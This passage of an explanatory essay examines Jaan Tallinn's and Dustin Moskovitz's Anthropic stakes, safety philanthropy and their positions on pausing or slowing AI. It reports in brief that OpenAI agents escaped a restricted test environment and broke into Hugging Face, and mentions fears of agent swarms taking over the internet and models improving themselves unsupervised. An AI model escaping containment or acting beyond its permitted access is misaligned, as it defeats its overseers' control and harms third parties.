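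Because of the transfer, Moskovitz does not stand to profit from those shares, but the money will not necessarily go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that he and Tuna mainly fund, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it in a one-off allocation to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Almost all of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014 came from the couple's Facebook fortune, so Moskovitz could afford to be one of the world's largest funders of AI safety without owning any of Anthropic.

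In November 2025 Coefficient awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

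That is good evidence for the value of safety grants, but weaker evidence for investing in AI labs to fund them, since profits from Facebook had already paid for these grants.

### What the listing makes spendable

Anthropic's record-breaking listing could change this. If Tallinn's stake is worth $15 billion, giving away 5% of it each year would come to $750 million annually, about 18 times what SFF listed for 2024. He would need to sell shares to do so, or donate them to organisations that could. The spring 2027 date that applies to many employees may not apply to him or to Moskovitz's nonprofit, because early investors can have separate agreements about when they may sell. Current and former employees also had an earlier chance in February 2026, when Anthropic let them sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where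 will it go?*

The two investors will be among many new donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to ABC News. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Her estimate assumes that donors spend 10% of their charitable assets each year, which is optimistic. Many rich people take years to start giving on a large scale, and such pledges are often not legally binding.

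Even a fraction of that sum would make each extra dollar for AI safety less valuable. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued before the listing that a donation this year is worth more if a great deal of money will reach the cause next year. Tallinn's investment locked up his money while the field was small and will release it when many other people have money to give. The stake has grown so much that the investment was probably still a good trade financially. But the money will do less for AI safety than the dollar amount suggests, particularly if there are not enough capable people to hire.

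### Safety funding that depends on a lab's share price

Once safety groups rely on money from Anthropic shares, their budgets will rise and fall with the share price. Nolan reports that the company's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading towards $1 trillion by late November. Cameron puts the first-day close at $1.27 trillion, which would make the fall smaller. TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny just when the case for it grew stronger.

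Tallinn's hedge assumes nearly the reverse, that high share prices and great danger come together. Either assumption could be right, depending on why the price moves. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, safety groups would have less money but also less urgent work. If they fell because a model had caused a disaster, the groups would lose funding when they needed it most. A donor can reduce this problem by selling early and holding other assets, though this weakens the hedge.

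Dependence could also affect what the groups are willing to say. Anthropic's updated safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Transformer notes that Karnofsky, who led work on the update and is now an Anthropic employee, has acknowledged that his colleagues could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. As of March 2026, several other safety organisations, including MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

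Rules like METR's cover donations from people inside the labs. A rule for Moskovitz or Tallinn is harder to write, because they do not work at Anthropic but their giving may come to depend on it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason. Her accusation is hard to assess, since a grantmaker may turn down a campaign for many reasons. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer, which reported the dispute, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

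Tallinn's published funding priorities are some evidence that his grants have not been determined by his shares in Anthropic. The priorities include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, all of which could reduce Anthropic's profits. Ellen told him that these proposals were too complicated and put too little pressure on the companies, and suggested funding local campaigns against data centres instead. Tallinn agreed that the list was out of date and passed her criticism on to the people revising it.

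## What the two men now say about halting or slowing AI

Some of the policies on Tallinn's list, such as speed limits, would let AI development continue under supervision. He has also called for a temporary halt, and the halt he wants has become broader since 2023. Moskovitz wants AI companies to go more slowly but has not joined calls for a pause.

### Tallinn's demands since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Tallinn signed it, as did Elon Musk. The letter asked governments to step in if the labs did not stop voluntarily. It encouraged labs to keep working on making existing systems safer and more reliable, so the request was narrower than the pause on "new research" that Semafor describes.

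No major lab paused. Anthropic did not sign, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. The company added that debate over different approaches to safety was helpful. In these comments, neither Clark nor the company said whether a pause was a good idea.

In the April 2023 Semafor interview in which he said "Plan A failed", Tallinn said the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model. A cap has no natural end date, unlike a six-month pause. It is also fairly easy to enforce at the frontier, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide and huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make.

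Semafor's reporter doubted that any regulation could work, since building killer robots might soon require only a laptop. That may be a fair worry about small models, but training a frontier model takes far more than a laptop. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone committed $517 billion to computing capacity in the 11 months to August 2026.

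A more serious weakness of a cap is that labs keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing. In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, Dina reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that same figure to the government. If governments had banned training above it in 2023, most of the 2026 Claude models would still have been legal. A useful cap would have to come down every year or so, and each reduction would mean another political fight.

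By December 2026 Tallinn wanted governments to stop all training of new models. He told the BBC that AI's capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop". Taken literally, his words refer only to AI helping to build AI, but the moratorium he proposed would also stop training runs that people design and manage themselves.

Existing models could stay in use during the halt. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), a report from the Anadolu news agency, describes the halt as temporary, to give governments and researchers time to develop better safeguards. Press accounts of the interview do not specify how long the halt would last, the minimum size of model it would cover, or a test for when training could resume.

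| Date | What would stop | For how long | Who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refused |
| April 2023 | Training runs above a computing limit | No end date given | Governments |
| December 2026 | Training of new models | Temporarily, no length reported | Governments |

Leaving existing models in use would make a moratorium much easier for businesses and the public to accept. But current models can already help researchers design better training methods, so the labs could spend the halt preparing for a large jump as soon as it ended.

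Some headlines made Tallinn's forecast sound more certain than it was. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports that he was asked what would happen if nobody acted to stop AI from escaping human control, and he replied that he expected extinction within a few years. This is still an extreme prediction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Randall, but Hubinger's estimate presumably allows for people acting to prevent this.

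Tallinn welcomed the US government's block on the release of an Anthropic model, but it is a much weaker measure than the one he wants. The company can still use the model internally, including to develop its successor, which is the loop that worries him. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports his fear that models could begin improving themselves without human intervention. That would probably happen inside a lab first.

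### Moskovitz's case for going slower

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, Moskovitz said he expects powerful AI soon and considers the technology really dangerous. He argued for slowing down partly on commercial grounds. He expects "something pretty bad" to happen and thinks the reaction will hurt both the labs and companies like Asana that build on their models. He said the best way to go fast is therefore to go "slower than we are".

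A chief executive could accept this argument for restraint without caring much about extinction, but it is hard for one company to act on it alone. If a careless competitor causes the accident, the careful company suffers from the backlash too, and it has already given up some of its lead. Moskovitz seems well aware of this. He said he had come to appreciate "Moloch", a nickname in these circles for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

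He did not conclude that governments should order a halt. He said a particular subgroup of effective altruists wants a pause, but "I'm not on that letter". He does favour regulation. When AI companies complain about a patchwork of rules, he responds, "Can we have one first?" He acknowledged contributing to only one restriction, on exports of advanced chips, which mainly slows China's labs.

The interview also shows that Moskovitz's fears grew after he started investing. When he invested in the AI company Vicarious in 2012, he thought the danger was science fiction. He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system disconnected from the internet and turn it off if something went wrong. Even around 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he thought such models could not do mathematics and would never scale. He later reviewed his predictions and found that he had been "totally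 wrong". Tallinn was already alarmed before he backed DeepMind, whereas Moskovitz funded work on AI safety for years while doubting that the technology would advance as quickly as it did.

He said of Anthropic that there is always a tension over whether creating capabilities also means creating dangerous ones, and that even safety research carries this risk. He called the tension "super real" and said he did not feel it was resolved. He also said that all the labs were using Anthropic's models to write code, "which is really crazy". If he was right, a company he had funded to promote safety was also helping its competitors move faster.

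His last known statements on the subject are in the New York Times profile of November 2026. He is not known to have called for a moratorium there or in his earlier posts about Anthropic's speed.

The two men disagree more about the remedy than the danger. Tallinn wants governments to impose a halt. Moskovitz wants some regulation and a slower pace, which he hopes companies will see is in their interest. Neither has publicly called his investment in Anthropic a mistake.

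### Anthropic's own call to slow down

Anthropic's position in 2026 is closer to Moskovitz's than to Tallinn's. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His main example was OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Amodei's worry that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

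He followed this with a second essay on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles he proposes for legislation:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- models must undergo testing and auditing
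- outside evaluators work inside the labs, with access like an employee's
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves
- companies pace the frontier

Tallinn also favours speed limits, so he and Amodei now overlap on at least one kind of law.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number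 of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But the 2023 letter called for every lab to pause for more than four times as long, and Amodei's delay applies only to pre-training. Anthropic could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

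Amodei and Tallinn disagree about a full halt. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and said he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The company has also argued that a pause by one lab would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

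That last argument is a good one against pausing alone, but Tallinn is asking for a pause that applies to everyone. The harder objection to his plan concerns China. Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes this objection seriously in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and still prefers a halt. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Tallinn's BBC proposal, as reported, does not cover what to do if one large country refuses.

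Any agreement to slow AI development also needs a way to measure its speed. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed industry-wide limits based on measures including perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. Dina reports that Kaplan agreed loss has advantages. It has remained useful for years while models have outgrown one benchmark after another, and a lab can check it before reinforcement learning begins.

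He objected to relying on loss alone. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and a lab can make the figure look worse without weakening the model. He noted that, by OpenAI's own numbers, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.902. Lower is better, yet o3 was much stronger at mathematics and other reasoning problems. Under a limit on loss, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the more advanced model. Such a limit would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the riskier way to make progress.

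Tallinn's 2023 compute cap would have a similar flaw if it counted only pre-training, but not if it counted all the computing used in training. A moratorium avoids much of the problem because an inspector has to establish only whether a company is training a model, not how capable the model is. Someone would still have to decide whether updating an existing model counts as training.

Tallinn's 2023 complaint about the labs' public inaction applies less to Anthropic now that Amodei, its chief executive, has asked for a slowdown and delayed a model. This is some evidence that it was worth having people who worry about AI in charge of a frontier lab. It is weak evidence that Anthropic's early investors made the difference, since nothing suggests that Tallinn or Moskovitz had any part in the delay. Amodei also considers six weeks a long time mainly because the race is crowded, and Tallinn feared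 in 2021 that he was adding to that race.

### Holding shares while asking for a halt

Tallinn can own billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic and want governments to stop its main activity without being a hypocrite, because the halt he wants would apply to everyone. An airline shareholder can likewise support a tax on jet fuel. If Tallinn sold his shares tomorrow, another investor would own them and Anthropic would train the same models. He would be inconsistent if he asked for a halt that exempted Anthropic, or objected when a government restricted it, but he has praised the block on its model.

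Tallinn also seems to be arguing against his own financial interest. Randall reports that AI-related shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, though Anthropic was not yet listed. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors would not necessarily mind such calls unless the companies really meant to stop using more computing power and training models. Tallinn, unlike Amodei, is more or less proposing that. If a moratorium took a third off Anthropic's share price, a $15 billion stake would lose $5 billion.

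Critics of the industry have two replies, both of which the BBC noted alongside the interview. One is that predictions of catastrophe are advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. This fits Tallinn poorly. He was worried about AI in 2009, before he owned any of it, and he gave the BBC interview after the listing, too late to raise the price of the offering. He also wants governments to ban next year's models, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to request.

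The other reply is that rules protect the companies already in front. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made this charge in September, claiming that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power with Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), an open letter timed for the listing, likewise accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Its signatories include two people close to Tallinn's work: Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares of MIRI, with whom Tallinn had discussed his doubts about investing. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so the signatories agree more about Anthropic than about what governments should do.

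This second charge is more serious, because a rule can protect a company whatever its supporters intend. Under Tallinn's moratorium, Anthropic could keep selling Claude, which helped bring its revenue to an annual rate of more than $65 billion by July 2026. No newcomer could train a rival, and Anthropic would save the cost of developing new models. But investors have valued the company at more than $1 trillion because they expect it to grow enormously, and it has promised to pay for a lot of computing capacity it might no longer need. A short halt might leave Anthropic better off than its smaller competitors, but a long one would probably cost its shareholders a lot of money.

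Tallinn's forecast also makes the illiquidity of his shares more pressing. If he expects extinction within a few years unless governments intervene, he has a strong reason to sell as soon as he is allowed and spend the money on getting governments to act.
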